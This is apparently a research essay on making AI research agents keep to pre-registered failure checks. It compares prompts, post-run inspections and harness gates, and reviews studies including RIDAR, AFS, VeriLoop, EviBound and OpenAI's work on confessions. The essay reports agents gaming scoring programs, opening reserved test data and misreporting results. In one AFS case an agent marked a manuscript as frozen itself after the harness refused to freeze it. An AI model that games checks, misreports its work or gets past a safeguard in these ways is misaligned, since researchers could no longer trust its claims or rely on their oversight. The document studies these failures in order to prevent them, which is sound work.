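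*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) proposes a less strict requirement, that agents be able to state on request the conditions under which their conclusions would no longer hold. That would help readers challenge a conclusion. But an agent that names those conditions only after seeing its results can choose ones it already knows do not apply.

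## Making agents keep to their registered checks

An agent can accept a rule, write it into its plan and then break it without noticing. *The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an AI agent that did this twice while building a program to name songs during live shows by the band Goose. Meiklejohn told the agent to keep its training and test data separate, and its report showed a clean split. But the agent had grouped recordings into pairs and split the pairs at random, so the same performance could appear in both training and test pairs.

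A written method for the second attempt was meant to prevent such failures. It reserved 25 recordings for a final test and ruled out the first attempt's shortcut of treating the first and last 90 seconds of a recording as composed music and the rest as improvisation. The agent's first program used the shortcut again, and the agent opened 22 of the 25 reserved recordings while it was still choosing a method. A label in a data file marked the recordings as reserved, but nothing stopped the agent from opening them.

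### Prompt, inspection or gate

A developer can put a rule in the agent's instructions, in an inspection after the run, or in a gate. For the rule that an agent must register its failure checks before training, the options look like this:

| Place | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instructions tell the agent to register its checks first | The agent can forget the rule, misread it or work around it |
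| Inspection afterwards | A person or program looks for the registration when the run is over | The agent has already spent the compute and seen the results |
| Gate | The harness won't start training until it holds a frozen list of checks | A bad list can satisfy the gate, and the gate can block sound work |

Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, found good evidence that prompts are a weak way to restrain agents. They told agents not to use certain test files for developing methods, but left the files where the agents could open them. Agents exploited test cases or gamed the scoring program in 48% of the runs that had a score to improve, and in 88% of the runs based on machine learning competitions. These figures combine both kinds of cheating, and locking the test files would have prevented only some of it. An AI detector counted these cases. On a separate set of runs, it found 83%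 of the violations that human experts had marked, and 87% of its reports were correct.

A different problem with inspecting runs after they finish is that researchers who read the logs often form wrong impressions, according to *automated alignment runs are hard to study*.

Stopping a run that fails inspection doesn't help much either. The IdeaHorizon team's *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes AFS (Agent for Science), a harness for research projects that last for days. An earlier version inspected each stage of the work and ended any run that failed. The team recorded 87 stages that failed inspection, and the agents later corrected only 11 of them. The team kept the inspections as information for reviewers and moved the firm rules into gates. It ranks gates as the strongest option, followed by inspections and then prompts. This ranking is plausible, but it is based on the team's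 experience rather than a controlled test.

### From draft to released claim

A harness could enforce registered checks in six steps.

1. **Write.** The agent drafts its checks, and the harness rejects any entry that lacks a test, a threshold or a consequence.
2. **Freeze.** The harness computes a hash of the list and stores it with the date somewhere the agent can't write.
3. **Run.** The harness starts training only if a frozen list exists, and it logs every run. AFS also compares the settings of each planned experiment with the frozen plan before anything starts.
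4. **Compare.** A program runs the registered tests on the stored outputs and puts each result beside its threshold.
5. **Release or withhold.** The agent may make only the claims that the results allow. In the honesty experiment, the harness would withhold "the model is more honest" and release the three counts.
6. **Log amendments.** If the plan changes, the harness keeps both versions and records when the change happened, who made it and why.

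A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so anyone can check whether a list is still the one the agent froze. But the hash doesn't show when the agent wrote the list. An agent that controls the records could write a new list after the experiment and compute a new hash, so someone has to keep a dated copy elsewhere, such as in a public code repository.

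Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit of their own system in *VeriLoop*. The system's ledger of claims can show that nobody reworded a claim after the latest evidence, but not that the claim existed before the experiment. In their demonstration, they registered four hypotheses, trained 42 image classifiers and then rebuilt the ledger for technical reasons, so readers have to rely on their account of what the first ledger contained.

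To change a frozen plan in AFS, an agent must give a reason. The software works out what changed instead of relying on the agent's summary, keeps the old version frozen, and starts no new experiments under the plan until the amendment is finished. Each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, so a change to an old entry is easy to detect. An agent that could rewrite the whole log could recompute all the hashes, which is another reason to keep a copy elsewhere.

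In one IdeaHorizon project, the harness refused to freeze a manuscript because a reviewer had asked for revisions. The agent then resaved the manuscript with a field marking it as frozen, and wrote in the record that it did this because the real tool had refused. AFS now rejects any save by an agent that sets this field, so only the harness can mark a manuscript as frozen.

In another project, an agent met twelve registered conditions but put a question number before each condition's name. The counting program found no matching names and recorded zero, while the agent reported that 11 of 12 were fulfilled. Nobody saw an error until a later stage halted instead of writing the paper. It would be safer for the harness to fill in the check names itself.

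### Who writes, runs and judges

An agent that writes its own checks, runs them and decides whether it passed can favour its own result at each step. A team can divide these steps so that no single session does all three.

| Task | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write the checks | The agent running the experiment, plus a fresh session or a specialist | The agent knows the code, and the others have no plan to defend |
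| Freeze the list | The harness | The agent can't backdate it |
| Run the checks | The harness, or a separate session if a check needs new code | The agent can't rerun a check until it passes |
| Judge the results | A program for numerical thresholds; otherwise a different model, or a person if a safety decision depends on the claim | A different judge is less likely to share the agent's mistake |
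| Approve amendments | A person or session that has not seen the results | Nobody can adjust the plan to fit them |

AFS provides some separation by having one part run the experiment and report whether the data are credible, while another decides whether to keep the hypothesis. But the part that decides also wrote the hypothesis, and every run with a recorded model used the same family of models. If both parts tend to miss the same errors, dividing the work between them won't fix that.

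VeriLoop gives its AI auditor the code, logs and report, but not the agent's account of what it did. When Yang and colleagues also gave two Claude models that account, neither model changed its majority verdict on any of 16 projects. That sample is too small to show that a persuasive summary does no harm, and leaving the summary out has no downside.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a similar test of auditors. The researchers took 50 claims from each of three research agents, inflated 25 of them, and asked auditors to find the false ones and cite evidence from the run. In one case the evidence had survived but was scattered across separate experiments. A harness can avoid this by storing each check's input, output and verdict in one record.

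### EviBound and missing evidence

Ruiying Chen, who was not part of Anthropic's August study, tested gates meant to catch a simple kind of false report, in which an agent says it has finished a task but can't produce the evidence (*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, 2025). Before a run, the agent must list the files and measurements that would prove success, and three AI agents must approve the list. After the run, a program checks a separate experiment log to see whether the run finished and produced those files.

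Chen wrote eight short tasks, such as training a small image model, and ran each one once per system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Chen counted false completions on all eight tasks with instructions alone, on two with only the gate after the run, and on none with both gates. The two gates raised the total running time from 24 to 26 minutes.

These numbers overstate how much the gates helped. Logging was optional in the instructions-only version, so an agent could do a task properly and still count as having made a false claim. According to Chen's case studies, the gate in the middle version had already blocked both of the "false completions". The extra gate before the run therefore prevented two wasted runs, but it didn't stop any false claims that the other gate had missed. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about whether the middle version completed five tasks or six.

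An agent may save a file in one run but not in the next, so one run per task may not be enough. Chen argues that it is enough because a file either exists or doesn't, but that only describes the result of a single run.

Two features of EviBound would be dangerous in a system for failure checks. First, an agent can remove measurements it has promised. In one task, the agent promised eight measurements but had written code for only five, so the gate rejected its list. The agent removed the other three and passed. An agent could do the same to drop a check that is hard to run. Second, if a measurement falls outside its promised range after the run, EviBound sends the task back so that the agent can revise the list. An agent could then move a threshold it has just missed.

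EviBound would also have approved the honesty experiment, because the run finished and the results file did contain a score of 75%.

### VeriLoop and reports that contradict their files

VeriLoop's mechanical gates trace each number in a report to the logs and search the code for suspicious patterns, such as a result typed in by hand. An AI auditor then looks for faults that take judgement to detect. Yang and colleagues tested both on 16 finished projects, nine clean and seven with a defect. They had planted five of the defects.

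| Reviewer | Defective projects blocked, of 7 | Clean projects blocked, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical gates | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 6 | 0 |
| Codex | 7 | 0 |
| Mechanical gates and Codex together | 7 | 2 |

The mechanical gates made one of their five blocks by luck. The report contained a wrong total, but the gates flagged numbers in rescaled units instead, and still flagged them after the researchers corrected the total. The gates missed a script that divided the errors in one segment of the data by the size of the whole dataset, and a conclusion that went beyond the results. One of the clean projects they blocked described a change as "1.4598 percentage points below" the comparison, while the log recorded −1.4598.

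When added to Codex, the gates caught no additional defects and blocked two sound projects. They are still useful because they run in milliseconds and are free. Yang and colleagues recommend that the gates block a project only for suspicious code and send warnings about numbers to the auditor. That seems right, since warnings about numbers caused both false alarms.

Codex's perfect score is weak evidence, because catching seven out of seven is compatible with a true detection rate of about 65%. The researchers also reclassified one project as clean after reviewing their own labels, and under the original label Codex would have caught seven of eight. They finished writing the mechanical gates after seeing all 16 projects. They then tried the gates on 21 new tasks, but none of the 18 completed reports had the defect its task was designed to provoke, so the gates' detection rate on new work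 is unknown.

Some of VeriLoop's gates also depend on what the agent declares, including how many seeds it ran and whether it used test data to choose a method. The harness could fill in these entries from its own run log instead.

### AFS and a refuted hypothesis

The IdeaHorizon team describes how AFS works but reports no benchmark. The team's most useful example is an overnight simulation of the Ising model, a simple model of magnetism whose critical temperature physicists can calculate exactly. The agent registered the hypothesis that its estimate of this temperature, from a particular weighted fit to the data, would fall within two standard errors of the exact value.

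| Method of fitting | Estimate | Distance from the exact value of 2.269185 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted, as registered | 2.268776 | 2.8 standard errors | Refuted |
| Unweighted | 2.269287 | 1.2 standard errors | Supported |

The first complete draft reported that the hypothesis was supported. It described the weighted method and plotted the weighted fit, but gave the unweighted number. Four rounds of AI review missed the mismatch, but a human caught it. AFS then changed its verdict to refuted.

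The registered plan specified which number counted, so the mismatch was easy to resolve once someone noticed it. But AFS had frozen the plan, kept the records and reviewed the draft four times without detecting the mismatch. A program could have caught the error by computing the verdict from the registered fit and comparing it with the draft. This works only if the plan names the method of analysis, because a threshold of two standard errors alone would have allowed either verdict.

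The team hasn't tested AFS with each gate switched off in turn, though it says this is one of the comparisons readers will most want. Until someone does this, nobody can say how much of the agents' good behaviour is due to the gates.

### Satisfying the form of a gate

If a gate requires a threshold, an agent will supply one even if it is meaningless. An earlier version of AFS required every hypothesis to have a numerical test. For a historical question with nothing to measure, the model wrote that a 30-year gap would weaken the hypothesis and a 20-year gap would refute it. Another rule required at least five citations. It was easy to satisfy by scattering references through the text, but a short paper with three good references failed.

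AFS now asks for the source of every numerical threshold and lets agents register a condition in words if they have no good number. This removes the reason to invent a number, but somebody has to judge whether the evidence meets the worded condition. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which turns research claims into tests that a program can run, warns that passing such a test doesn't certify the claim. AI agents reviewed its tests, and nobody has shown that the tests would pass human review. The tests raised no false alarms in 19 sound cases, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 15%.

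Even a full set of sensible checks can miss an error. Meiklejohn reports that a review system for the song project passed every check but accepted a wrong interpretation of the audio.

One remedy is to make the agent show that each check can fail. Before the list is frozen, the harness could run every check on a deliberately broken version of the experiment. For the honesty experiment, it could replace 40 lies with gibberish and confirm that the check on unreadable answers fails. IdeaHorizon did something similar with a script that checks whether a prediction was frozen before the experiment testing it. When run on a case in the wrong order, the script failed as it should. An agent could still pick a fault that the check easily catches, so someone else should choose the fault. The demonstration also doesn't help with a failure that nobody put on the list.

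### Whether gates hold back research

Wen and colleagues had good reason to give their weak-to-strong agents no fixed workflow. In development runs, agents made to propose ideas, plan, write code, run a quick test, train fully and analyse the results, in that order, did worse than agents with no prescribed steps. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, agents following the fixed order rushed into full training, while agents free to choose first ran a small experiment to see whether the assumption held.

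The finding comes from preliminary runs that the team did not repeat at full scale, and it concerns agents' scores rather than the truth of their claims. In Anthropic's later study of ten alignment failures, agents found effective methods even though they needed approval before each training run. No group worked without that step, so the agents might have done better without it, but the results show that a fixed step before training doesn't rule out good results.

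Registered checks can restrict what an agent claims without restricting how it explores, including any quick tests of its assumptions. The harness would release new test questions only after the agent had finished exploring and frozen its method and checks. AFS makes a similar distinction when agents study existing records. A run labelled exploratory can't count towards a registered condition, because an agent can't confirm an idea with the same material that suggested it.

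This should avoid most of the harm that Wen and colleagues saw, though nobody has tested it. It also needs a steady supply of new test material, because researchers can otherwise keep revising an analysis after seeing its results, as Thomas and colleagues point out. In Meiklejohn's project, each new Goose show provided unseen evidence, but only until the agent used it to decide what to do next. An alignment team would have to write new questions for each major claim, or at least keep a large reserve of questions that the agent can't open.

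### Cost and blocked work

How much time gates take depends heavily on what they check. In one 131-minute round of the Ising study, AFS spent 26 minutes on the simulation itself, 47 on preparing and monitoring it, 27 on securing and checking the evidence, and 30 on review, writing and coordination. The last two took up over 40% of the round, although some of the writing would be necessary even without gates.

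The IdeaHorizon team suggests deciding how much checking a study needs by asking how people would otherwise discover a wrong result. The Ising model has an exact answer, so a single comparison with it might be enough. Most alignment experiments have no such answer, so the heavier process is easier to justify, at least for results that might affect whether a developer releases a model. For a quick test of an early idea, an agent could register two or three checks that use stored outputs.

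Gates also block sound work, as VeriLoop did with two of nine clean projects. They do less harm if a failed check limits what the agent may claim but lets the run continue. The agent can then repeat the check on new data, if the plan allows it, or publish a narrower claim. Vaccaro notes that a plan can also commit to reporting an estimate with its margin of error. Readers would then still see a result that fell just short of a threshold, and could judge it for themselves.

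*A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* accepts a similar drawback. Its system records an agent's hypotheses during a run and flags any mismatch with the final diagnosis, so agents score lower than they would on the final answer alone. A research harness could use the same comparison to find flaws that an agent mentioned during a run but left out of its report.

### Training agents to report their own failings

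Developers might train an agent to admit its omissions instead of trying to catch them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second report after its main answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed them, and notes any uncertainties. In training, OpenAI rewarded the report only for honesty and didn't let it affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated could keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

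In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If the model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in about a fifth of those.

OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge in its main answers by labelling sentences with false word counts. The same judge graded its confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that admitting to a trick is usually easier than inventing a convincing denial.

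A related method may help against deliberate deception. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. The models later admitted to hidden goals as well. Questioning them identified those goals with a score of 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for models without the training.

None of this work tested agents that run experiments and write papers. It suits flaws that agents notice and leave uncorrected, which were common in AutoResearchEval. It would help less in the honesty experiment if the agent never realised that the script credited gibberish, because OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from real confusion. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer questions honestly without disclosing what nobody thought to ask about. A list of registered failures could supply some of the missing questions, and the harness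 could check the answers against the files.

Combining confessions with gates can give agents a reason not to confess. Confessions work in training because the model loses no reward by admitting a fault. But if a harness withholds a claim whenever an agent confesses, and the agent's reward depends on its claims, confessing can lower that reward. Developers would need to keep these penalties out of training, or rely on the registered tests to block claims and use confessions only to decide where to look for problems.

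### The comparison nobody has run

No published experiment seems to compare research agents with and without registered failure checks. The closest is a trial by Siow and colleagues, which used a general list of 14 kinds of violation instead of checks written for each experiment. A model monitored each run, reported problems to the agent, and kept the session open until it had reviewed everything. Across 60 pairs of runs on the same tasks, the average number of violations left at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4.

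This substantial drop suggests that agents correct many faults when an external monitor objects. But about 60% of the reduction came from better citations and more accurate reporting, so the experiments themselves may have improved less than the total suggests. The same model both monitored the runs and helped count the violations afterwards. It probably overlooked some of the same faults both times, which would make the monitoring look more effective than it was. In eight pairs, the monitored run ended with more violations, mostly because the monitor had missed them.

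A trial of registered checks could randomly assign agents to four conditions with the same model and compute budget.

| Condition | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Instructions only | Follows a general request to be rigorous |
| Late checks | Writes and runs failure checks after seeing its results |
| Registered checks | Writes the checks before training; the harness freezes them but enforces nothing |
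| Registered checks with a gate | Does the same, but the harness runs the checks and withholds claims that fail |

Comparing late checks with registered ones would show whether the timing of the checks matters. Without the late checks, a good result might only mean that agents do better when someone makes them think about failure. The difference between the two registered conditions would show what enforcement adds.

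The organisers would need tasks whose right answers they know. Half could contain a flaw that makes a useless method look good, such as a faulty scoring script, a leaked test set or a broken baseline. The other half would be sound and leave room for a real improvement. Some flaws should come from past experiments, because planted ones may be too easy to catch. Every AI auditor in the VeriLoop study caught all five planted defects, but Claude Sonnet missed one of the two natural ones in every attempt.

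The main outcomes would be the share of flawed tasks that lead to a false claim and the share of sound tasks that lead to a true one. The organisers should remove any mention of checks from each report and give it to graders who don't know which condition produced it. They should also measure how well each agent's best method works on hidden data, since a gate that prevents false claims by discouraging good research would not be worth using.

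*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) is a partial model for such a trial. Its developers removed one part of a research system at a time and ran each version on the same ten topics. Without self-repair, for example, the system completed six topics instead of ten. But the developers gave the system several attempts at each topic and used the best one. A trial of false claims has to count every attempt, because its purpose is to measure the bad ones.

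If the gate cut false claims from 40% to 20%, the trial would need about 80 flawed tasks in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Adding 80 sound tasks to each of the four conditions would bring the total to 640 runs. At the $22 per agent-hour that Wen and colleagues paid, five-hour runs would cost about $70,000, roughly four times as much as their original experiment.
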